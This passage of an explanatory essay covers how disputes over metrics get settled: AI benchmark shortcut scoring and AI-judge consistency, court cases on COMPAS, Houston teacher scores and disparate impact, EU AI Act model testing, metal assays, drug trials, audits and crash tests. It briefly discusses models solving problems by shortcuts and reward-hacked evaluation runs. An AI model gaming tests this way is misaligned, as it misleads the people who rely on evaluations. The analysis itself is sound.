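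Other disputes may be genuine differences over what a solution is for. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size from the sixth root of the number, tested nearby primes and found the answer. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. Yet every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so a matching product proves the answer correct. An engineer who needed the factors could reasonably accept a solution that an examiner could reasonably fail.

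The choice of metric affects the rankings. GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers of the 11 models in the main test, with 48.1% against 46.9% for Kimi-K3. When only correct answers without a shortcut were counted, Kimi-K3 led GPT-5.5 by 41.7% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose to second place with 40.4%, but it had an advantage because it was one of the three judges and could not judge its own solutions. Both of the other judges had to agree to flag one of its solutions, instead of two out of three.

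In an experiment that bears on the GPT-5.4 dispute, Ren and colleagues also told models not to use shortcuts. With the strictest instructions, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly gave up instead of finding a proper solution. On these hard problems, counting shortcuts as failures gave a close estimate of what the models could do without them. On some easier competition problems, the ban led models to find more proper solutions, so counting shortcuts as failures there would have underestimated their ability.

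A grader's instructions can matter more than the choice of grader. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested this with 378 player actions from an AI-refereed war game, keeping the dice rolls fixed so that only the rulings could change the outcomes. When the rulebook set a difficulty that the AI judge could adjust, running the judge again changed 3% to 6% of outcomes. When the judge set the difficulty alone, a second run changed 14% to 16%. Replacing one judge model with another added only about three percentage points to the share of outcomes that changed. The test measured consistency rather than accuracy, and a judge tied to a bad rulebook would be consistently wrong. Epstein cautions that nobody has yet shown that the grading of ordinary AI work behaves the same way.

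Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of passes moved by only eight, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. The pass rate would look stable, but a conclusion drawn from a few rulings could still fail. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings. At the rates Epstein measured for judges who set the difficulty alone, about two of those would change on a second run.

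## Court and regulatory decisions about metrics

Courts and regulators can impose a decision on parties who still disagree. Judges have ruled on how officials may use a score, whether the people it affects must be able to check it, and how large a disparity a claimant must show. They have seldom said which measure of accuracy or fairness is right. Legislators have sometimes set a metric in law, and disputes are then about what the metric leaves out and who checks compliance.

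### A COMPAS score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge refused probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

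Loomis appealed on the ground that using the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered his arguments that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the score improperly took account of his sex.

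The court rejected all three. Loomis could not see how the software weighed his answers, but he could see the scores and check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report. The score did not deny him an individual sentence because it was only one factor among several. The court barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry five warnings:

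1. Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the formula weighs factors.
2. The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
4. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
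5. Northpointe developed the tool for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court came closest to addressing the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe in its third warning. It cited ProPublica's finding about false positives and noted that Northpointe disagreed, but said it was "not in a position to evaluate or opine on" the reliability of the research. The timing made a fuller answer unlikely. Lawyers argued the case in April 2016, and ProPublica published in May. Northpointe replied on 8 July, according to Hamilton (2019) in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, and the court ruled five days later. Loomis had also not brought a constitutional equal protection claim, the natural way to argue about unequal treatment of groups.

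Northpointe asked to file a brief on COMPAS's history and accuracy, and the court refused without giving a reason. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result of the case, called the refusal a mistake: "The court needed all the help it could get." At the hearing, the lawyers for both sides could answer few of the justices' questions about how COMPAS worked. Abrahamson pointed out that the court could have taken Northpointe's financial interest into account when weighing its brief.

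The court did favour calibration when it considered sex. Both sides appeared to accept that men reoffend more often than women on average, and the court reasoned that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both men and women. This resembles Northpointe's argument from base rates, but the court applied it only to sex, and added that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex in choosing the sentence.

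The warnings advise caution but don't specify how much a judge should discount a score. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they considered it, which would have given an appeals court an explanation to review. Loomis's judge had not seen all the warnings, but he said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court upheld it.

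### A secret score in Houston

Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by EVAAS, a score that the software company SAS calculated from students' test results. The software compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error. Teachers whose result fell below −2 went into the lowest of five groups. The rating therefore depended on the certainty of the estimate as well as the students' progress. If a teacher's students made 3 points less progress than the state average, a standard error of 1.4 would give −2.1 and the lowest rating, while a standard error of 1.6 would give −1.9 and a better one.

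The Houston Independent School District set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas separated two questions: whether SAS, which produced the scores, had calculated a score correctly from the right data, and whether a correctly calculated score measured good teaching.

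The teachers had a strong case about how their scores were calculated. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The union's expert had much more access to the code than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores. Each score also depended on other teachers' results, so correcting one could change all the rest. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate individual scores, partly because it would have to pay for the whole analysis again.

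Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. In 1982, an appeals court ruled in the controllers' favour because the laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so they could not run their own tests. Smith found that Houston's teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and refused to dismiss their claim before trial. He wrote that SAS did not have to reveal its trade secrets, but that if a public body's secret formula can't be reconciled with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

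The teachers lost on whether the score measured the right thing. They argued that it was volatile, biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, and often at odds with other measures of teaching. But a policy passes the constitutional test if officials could rationally believe that it serves a legitimate goal, and Smith held that the test lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the union's experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Under that standard, officials can choose a poor metric, and a court will strike it down only if it is absurd, such as rating teachers by a baseball team's record.

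The district stopped using EVAAS in 2016 and settled the case in October 2017, before trial (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to advise on appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

Loomis and the Houston teachers were both scored by secret formulas, but a Houston teacher could lose a job over the score, while Loomis's judge said the score had made no difference to the sentence. Loomis could also check most of the facts about him that went into his score, whereas a Houston teacher would also have needed the results of other teachers' students. Neither ruling gives people a general right to see a formula or protects them from one that works as intended but measures the wrong thing.

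### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

US employment law comes closer to specifying a metric. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from using a practice that has a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantages a racial group or one sex, unless the employer can justify it. The worker doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The worker first shows a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact.

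Employers and workers have used two measures at the first stage. The four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines, compares selection rates:

selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' hiring rates as evidence of a disparity. If an employer hires 14% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.7. The other measure is statistical significance, for which courts usually require a p-value below 5%, corresponding to a gap of about two standard deviations.

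The two measures can conflict because the four-fifths rule depends only on the size of the gap, while statistical significance also depends on the number of people. If a small firm hires 3 of 10 black applicants and 5 of 10 white applicants, the ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths limit, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. Under the federal guidelines, a large gap based on small numbers may not count.

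### Hair tests in the Boston police

The opposite conflict arose in Boston, where the police department tested officers' hair for drugs every year. Ten black plaintiffs, most of them former officers, challenged the test after positive results for cocaine. They denied using it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) gives the totals for 1999 to 2006, which neither side disputed:

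| | Black officers and cadets | White officers and cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 4,222 | 10,885 |
| Positive results | 55 | 30 |
| Share positive | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Share passing | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The ratio of the passing rates was 0.99, so the department easily met the four-fifths rule. But if race had made no difference, about 24 of the 85 positive results would have come from black officers and cadets. The actual number was 55, more than seven standard deviations higher.

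The trial judge ruled for the department. According to Califano and Kappelman (2012), two lawyers writing about the decision, he held that the rule concerned selection rates and that looking at failures instead missed its point. They concluded that employers should look at statistics from several angles, because another perspective on the same data "may yield a more favorable outcome". The choice of perspective was decisive here because the white failure rate was about a fifth of the black rate, so a four-fifths rule applied to failures would have found a large disparity.

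The appeals court reversed the decision. It accepted that the size of a gap could matter, since very small gaps are unlikely to reveal hidden discrimination. In a million coin tosses, for example, 50.1% tails would be statistically significant but trivial. But the court knew of no accepted test for when a gap is large enough to matter, and thought that letting judges and juries decide case by case would be unpredictable.

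The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit also showed how badly the four-fifths rule could work as a substitute. A department with 500 black and 1,200 white officers would pass if a policy led it to fire 90 black officers and no white ones, because it would keep 82% of its black officers and 100% of its white officers. It would fail if it gave raises to 3 of the black officers and 12 of the white ones, because the ratio of the two groups' rates would be 0.6, though this policy would affect far fewer people and do them less harm. Applying the rule to firing rates rather than retention rates wouldn't solve the problem, because firing a single black officer and no white ones would then count as a disparity.

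The court concluded that statistical significance was enough for the first stage. It accepted the risk of lawsuits over trivial gaps because small gaps are hard to prove without a lot of data and an employer can still defend a practice at the later stages. If the original gap is small, a worker will also struggle to show that an alternative practice would reduce it.

A drawback of this solution is that the result depends on the size of the department. In a department one-twentieth the size of Boston's, with the same rates of positive results, the gap would have been only about 1.7 standard deviations. Its officers would have failed to show a disparity even though they faced the same risk. Other appeals courts disagree about whether the size of a gap matters, so the same figures may lead to a different ruling elsewhere in the country.

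The two sides also disagreed about whether the test was accurate. The officers' experts argued that cocaine from the surroundings binds more readily to hair with more melanin, and the department's experts answered that urine and blood tests showed similar racial differences. The court left the question of accuracy to the later stages, because the first stage concerns only whether results differ by race. An employer's tool can therefore have a disparate impact even if every decision it makes is correct, and a tool that makes many mistakes can have none if its results are similar across races. The false positive rates that ProPublica compared and Northpointe's predictive values are not part of the first stage.

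The case returned to the appeals court in 2016. Mealey's (2017) reports that the judges found the hair test job-related but held that a trial could still show that another method would meet the department's needs with less impact on black workers. In 2023, Boston agreed to pay $2.6 million to settle the case.

### The unfinished case against Workday

Employers who use automated screening now face the same law. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large companies use to handle job applications. The plaintiffs allege that its screening tools disadvantage black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

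No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025, the federal court in San Francisco let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Workday later argued that federal age-discrimination law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The San Francisco court disagreed, and in July 2026 it refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

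In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law and federal disability law to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The disability claim alleges that the software picks up indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that it looks only at qualifications and rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups".

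The plaintiffs can't see those tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge held in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. CDF Labor Law (2026) adds that Workday need not hand over its customers' applicant records, because its contracts say that the customers own them. The privilege has a purpose, since a company that had to disclose every internal test might run fewer of them. But Workday's public assurance is weak evidence while nobody outside the company can learn which metric it used. The plaintiffs could still seek applicant records from the employers, although combining data from many companies with different jobs would be slow and open to dispute.

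Federal agencies are less likely to settle the question. Bloomberg Government reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported Mobley earlier in the case but later deleted its guidance on measuring the impact of hiring software. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact when enforcing civil rights laws. The order did not repeal Title VII, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

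### New York City's impact ratio

New York City chose a metric in advance. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. As in the four-fifths rule, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate.

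If a tool advances 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.67. The city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish this result and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite it in a lawsuit.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the overall median. This makes tools easier to compare but can hide a disparity at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, then 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

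Specifying the metric also did not ensure that employers published it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software.

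The figures are not quite equivalent, since one company can account for several instances, and "potential" means that the auditors had not proved a violation. A company with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, or it may not use a tool the law covers, and only its internal records would show which. The city's rules narrow the law further by covering a tool only if its output outweighs every other criterion, overrides human conclusions or is the sole basis for a decision. A company can therefore conclude that it has nothing to publish if it decides that its recruiters give more weight to something else. The dispute has moved from how to measure bias to whether companies must measure it at all, and the department could settle many cases by asking companies for records of how they use their tools.

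### How courts handle rival experts

When a dispute over metrics does go to trial, each side usually hires an expert to defend the metric that favours it. Judges have three main ways to deal with these competing experts.

Courts can exclude unreliable evidence. In US federal courts, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges may consider whether others have tested and reviewed a method, its known error rate, and how widely specialists accept it. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail this test, but the Wisconsin court did not decide the question because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

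Such a test is most useful for excluding mistakes. A judge could have excluded ProPublica's claim that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than black defendants, because ProPublica's own table contradicted it. But false positive rates and predictive values are both standard, reproducible calculations, so a judge would probably have admitted both, leaving the original disagreement unresolved.

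A judge can also appoint an expert who works for neither side. In 1996, when thousands of women were suing the makers of silicone breast implants, a federal judge appointed four scientists to review evidence that the implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Two years later, they reported that the research did not support a link. A court-appointed expert could similarly run a disputed model in both sides' test harnesses, or inspect a secret formula under a confidentiality order. US judges seldom make such appointments, partly because they expect the parties to produce the evidence. A jury might also wrongly treat the court's expert as neutral on a question of values. An expert can calculate how many extra arrests a lower false positive rate would lead to, but has no special authority to say whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

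Australian courts often question rival experts together, and English courts can do the same. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. They then give evidence side by side, answer the judge's questions and may question each other. In the COMPAS dispute, the two sides could have used a joint statement to record that they agreed on the eight counts and the formulas and disagreed mainly about which metric to use. They might still have missed the 998 people wrongly included in the data, because both had worked from the same file. A judge who wants to catch that kind of error needs someone to check the original records.

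### Government powers to test AI models

Regulators can gather evidence that a court would have to wait for the parties to produce. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents. It can demand documents from a provider, the company that puts a model on the market. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the provider to give access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

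If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act uses training compute to help decide which models get the closest scrutiny. It presumes that a model has the capabilities that create EU-wide risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. Training compute is easier to verify than danger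 but doesn't always match it, so a provider may argue that its model does not pose such risks even though it exceeds the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing these risks.

The Act is much less precise about how models should be evaluated. Providers of models in the stricter category must test them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and a voluntary code of practice adds detail. But the Act does not specify a harness, a token budget or a score at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A provider and the Commission could therefore have the same disputes over elicitation and reward hacking that developers and outside testers have had.

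A provider has several chances to contest a finding. The Commission may open a structured dialogue before demanding access or ordering measures, and it can make the provider's own commitments binding instead of imposing other measures. It must state its grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. The provider can then go to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

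Those courts check whether the Commission's facts are accurate and whether its evidence supports its conclusions, but they traditionally give the Commission some latitude in complex technical judgements. A provider would have a good case if it could show that a faulty server had cut off its model's answers. Arguing that the Commission should have counted reward-hacked runs differently would be less likely to succeed, unless the Commission had departed from a rule it had announced.

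The US government also tests models before release, but as of November 2026 it had published little about the criteria it applied. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to such testing in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluated DeepSeek's models. It is reasonable to keep some test tasks secret, because publishing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could assist an attacker, and developers could train their models on known tasks. The government could still publish the metric, test conditions and threshold while keeping the tasks secret, as NIST does in part for its blind tests. Without those details, an outsider who learned that the government had objected to a model could not tell whether its testers had found a capability the developer missed or had set a stricter limit.

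## How other fields settle disputes over measurement

Courts and regulators usually step in after a disagreement over metrics has begun. In some other fields, the parties expect to disagree about measurements and settle on a procedure before anyone has a result to defend. Metals traders, drug companies, accountants, crash testers and experimental psychologists all have such procedures, and each procedure has a known way of failing.

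### A third laboratory for metal

Buyers of scrap and ore pay for the metal in the material, so an error of a fraction of a percent can cost one side tens of thousands of dollars. The buyer and seller therefore often run separate assays, or tests of the metal content. If their results are too far apart, a third laboratory, called the umpire, tests the same material.

Umicore's *Guidelines for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024) set out the steps for customers of its North American refineries who choose to exchange assays. The refiner takes several samples of the lot, including one for itself, one for the customer and one for an umpire. The two sides exchange results simultaneously, so neither can adjust its figure to suit the other's. If the results differ by 0.3 percentage points or less, the final figure is their average. If they differ by more and the parties can't agree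 on a figure, the customer can have one of three named laboratories test the umpire's sample. The final figure is the middle of the three results, and whichever party's result was further from the laboratory's pays for the test.

Other contracts combine the results differently. Under Thompson Creek Metals' *Copper Concentrates Sales Agreement* (2016), if the umpire's result falls between the other two, the parties average it with the nearer one. Suppose a refiner finds 60.0% gold in a 100-kilogram lot and the customer finds 60.5%. The gap exceeds 0.3 points, so the lot goes to an umpire:

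| Umpire's result | Final figure, Umicore's rule | Final figure, Thompson Creek's rule | Who pays for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.1% | 60.1% | 60.05% | Customer |
| 60.4% | 60.4% | 60.45% | Refiner |
| 60.7% | 60.5% | 60.5% | Refiner |

If gold costs $100 a gram, each tenth of a point is worth $10,000. In the second row, the customer would receive $40,000 more under Umicore's rule than if payment were based on the refiner's own assay.

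Once an umpire tests the lot, a customer who exaggerates can't push Umicore's final figure above both the refiner's and the umpire's results. Averaging is easier to exploit. If both sides measured 60.2% but the customer reported 60.5%, they would settle on 60.35%, and the customer would gain $15,000 without an umpire test. Exchanging results simultaneously makes this risky, because the customer doesn't know how close the refiner's figure will be.

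The limit itself is often a product of bargaining. Murray, in *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, compares two mines that sent gold to the refiner Asahi under the same limit of 0.10%. One mine's metal contained more arsenic and lead, which made repeated measurements vary more, and 27% of its lots went to an umpire, compared with 5% of the other's. Murray recommends checking a proposed limit against a formula:

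limit = *t* × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of repeated measurements, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of measurements the two laboratories average, and *t* comes from a standard statistical table. If *s* is 0.05 points and each laboratory averages four measurements, *t* is 2.45 at the usual 95% level and the limit is about 0.09 points. For Asahi's two mines, the formula gave limits of 0.32% and 0.064%, and 8% and 12% of lots would have gone to an umpire. Two evaluators of an AI agent could calculate a tolerance from repeated runs in the same way.

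The formula assumes that both laboratories are equally good, but Asahi won 80% of the umpire tests against one mine and 86% against the other. Murray attributes this partly to a refiner's greater resources and specialisation.

An umpire decides only how much metal there is. The contract has already settled which metals count and how to test for them. Under Thompson Creek's agreement, some other disagreements, such as whether a smelter's weighing equipment meets accepted standards, go to a referee. The referee must not have worked for either side in the past five years, except as a referee. Each side submits one position. If the two sides still can't agree, the referee must choose one of the positions, and the loser normally pays. An extreme position is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. A dispute over which metric to use would suit this kind of referee better than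 an umpire.

Some sellers save money by relying on a single neutral laboratory. The Mongolian Stock Exchange's *Trading Advertisement for Forward Contract of Mining Products* (2026), for a sale of 8,000 tonnes of copper concentrate, makes one independent organisation's assay final, although the organisation keeps half of each sample for a possible umpire. This works only if the laboratory is honest. In April 2020, the testing company ALS disclosed that about half its certificates for Australian export coal over the previous decade had been manually altered to make the coal look better, according to *Australia's ALS probe finds half of coal quality reports amended* (Nainan and Burton, 2020). Investigators found no evidence of bribery, and ALS gave no reason for the changes. Court documents on 13 shipments showed an average increase of 1.6% in the stated energy content. Two customers considered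 this within tolerance, which shows that a tolerance meant for honest error can also hide small dishonest changes.

### Drug trials and registered endpoints

A drug trial's primary endpoint is the main outcome by which researchers judge the treatment, such as survival after two years. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to publicly register a trial and its endpoints before enrolling the first patient. Anyone can then compare the registered endpoint with the published one.

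Registered and published outcomes often differ. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a 2015 review, found that in the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. The middle half of the studies gave figures from 17% to 45%. In 2019, *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 published trials. Of these, 4 were unregistered, 92 had registered only after finishing, and 74 had not registered a clear primary outcome. Among the remaining 389, 130 had changed at least one primary outcome. That left 259 trials, or 46% of the total, that had registered a clear primary outcome before finishing and had not changed it.

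Researchers can have a legitimate reason to change a trial's outcome, such as finding a more reliable way to measure recovery, but they seldom explain the change. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 trials had switched primary outcomes and that researchers justified the switch in only 16 of the 104. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, researchers mentioned the switch in none of the 23 trials that had one. Reviewers could judge its effect in 16 of the 23, and in six of those 16 it favoured a statistically significant result. According to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026), a 2024 study of stroke trials found that those with negative findings tended to omit registered outcomes, while those with positive findings tended to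 add new ones.

Trial registration lets readers see when researchers have switched outcomes, but it doesn't penalise the researchers. In a project that began in 2015, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading journals and sent letters correcting 58 of them. The journals published 23 of the letters.

A company that wants a firmer commitment can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a special protocol assessment. According to the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the company normally meets the agency and then submits its full plan before the trial begins. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. A written agreement covers the critical parts of the design, such as who can take part, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analyses.

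Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change the agreement only with the company's written consent or if the head of the reviewing division identifies a new scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. The agency's drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. An agreement doesn't guarantee approval, and it no longer binds the FDA if the company departs from the plan.

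A company that objects to a decision first takes its objection to the division and can then appeal to more senior officials, who may consult an outside advisory committee. The FDA is therefore both a party to the agreement and the judge of it, unlike an umpire laboratory. One reason for this arrangement is that deciding how much evidence patients need before a drug goes on sale requires public authority as well as technical skill.

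The best-known failure involved Amarin, which had agreed with the FDA to test whether its drug Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The trial succeeded, but in October 2013 the FDA rescinded the agreement because trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. Amarin appealed within the agency and lost. The company had less protection than the word "agreement" suggested, and Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail* (2009) had already reported that a revision of the programme might give that word less emphasis.

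Amarin was meanwhile running a trial of 8,179 patients that counted heart attacks, strokes and related events directly. These occurred in 17.2% of patients on Vascepa and 22.0% of those on a placebo, and in 2019 the FDA approved the drug for reducing the risk of such events. Some researchers suspect that the mineral oil in the placebo exaggerated the benefit. Both sides had originally accepted triglycerides as a stand-in for heart disease, but an appeal could not supply the missing evidence that lowering triglycerides reduced cardiovascular risk.

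### Auditors' opinions on company accounts

A company and its financial auditor work from criteria that neither of them wrote. US companies follow generally accepted accounting principles, while companies in many other countries follow international standards. Both specify, for example, when a sale counts as revenue, but they leave some estimates to judgement, such as how many customers will never pay their bills.

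Managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor tests a selection of the records and asks for corrections. An uncorrected error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit. ISA 705, an international auditing standard, then determines which kind of critical opinion the auditor must give:

| Problem | Material but limited | Material and pervasive |
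|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor gives a qualified opinion to accept the accounts except for a stated problem, an adverse opinion to reject them as a whole, and a disclaimer when unable to reach an opinion. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $20 million, the starting threshold would be $1 million. If managers refused to correct a $1.5 million overstatement of stock, the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion. If they left out a subsidiary that did most of the company's business, the auditor would give an adverse opinion.

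A company pays its financial auditor and can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. US rules make it harder to dismiss an auditor quietly. A listed company must report an auditor's departure within four business days. It must also describe any disagreement from roughly the past two years, even a resolved one, that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if it had gone unresolved. The company must then ask the former auditor for a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

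In October 2024, Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro, saying it could no longer rely on what managers told it. Super Micro disclosed the resignation six days later and said it disagreed with the decision. Its market value fell by about a third that day. A committee appointed by the board later found no evidence of misconduct, and a new auditor gave the accounts a clean opinion in February 2025, though the company reported weaknesses in its financial controls. Because the company had to disclose the resignation, investors learned of the dispute long before it was settled.

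The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors read the working papers from some of a firm's audits to see whether the evidence supported the opinion. They found too little evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates don't represent all audits, because inspectors favour risky ones. A poorly supported opinion can also still be correct.

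Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired gave the firm confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG's partners had the papers for some of those audits reviewed again before the inspectors saw them. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The leak undermined the inspections, just as giving a developer the held-out items undermines a benchmark.

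### Crash tests and dated ratings

Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars for consumers. Its founders set it up in response to public concern that legal standards were not keeping up with technology or road risks. It publishes its test procedures and scoring rules in advance. Independent laboratories crash cars taken from dealers or production lines, so that makers can't supply specially strengthened ones. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups are among its members. Carmakers can comment on the tests but don't decide the ratings.

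Euro NCAP's first results, in February 1997, covered seven small cars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* recounts that the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four for protecting adult occupants, while the Rover 100 got one. *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), from the British motoring organisation the AA, recalls a claim that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass. Leading manufacturers said that no car could get four stars. Anyone could test that claim, and the Volvo S40 disproved it five months later.

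Manufacturers also called the tests unfair, according to Matthew Avery, a longtime Euro NCAP participant quoted in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. A four-star result could not settle that complaint, because a car might do well in a test that has little to do with real accidents. Injury records are better evidence. The European Commission cites research in which cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in car-to-car collisions than those with two stars or no rating. Some of that difference could come from who buys and drives the higher-rated cars, but it supports the stars as a measure of protection.

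Carmakers responded much less to the separate rating for pedestrian protection. For years, only one car had earned four stars and fewer than 7% had earned three, while carmakers advertised their stars for occupant protection. In 2009, Euro NCAP introduced an overall rating that requires minimum performance in each area, including pedestrian protection.

Makers can also design too narrowly for a test. In 2012, a US insurers' institute began crashing cars into a barrier at the driver's front corner. Four years later, it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles, all with good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough on the passenger's side for a good rating.

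Euro NCAP makes its tests harder over time, so it dates its ratings and warns buyers not to compare stars from different years. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 but none when Euro NCAP retested the ageing design in 2017, mostly because the requirements had become stricter. Euro NCAP also limits comparisons of frontal-crash results to cars of similar weight, because a heavier car has an advantage in a collision with a lighter one.

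### Rivals who design an experiment together

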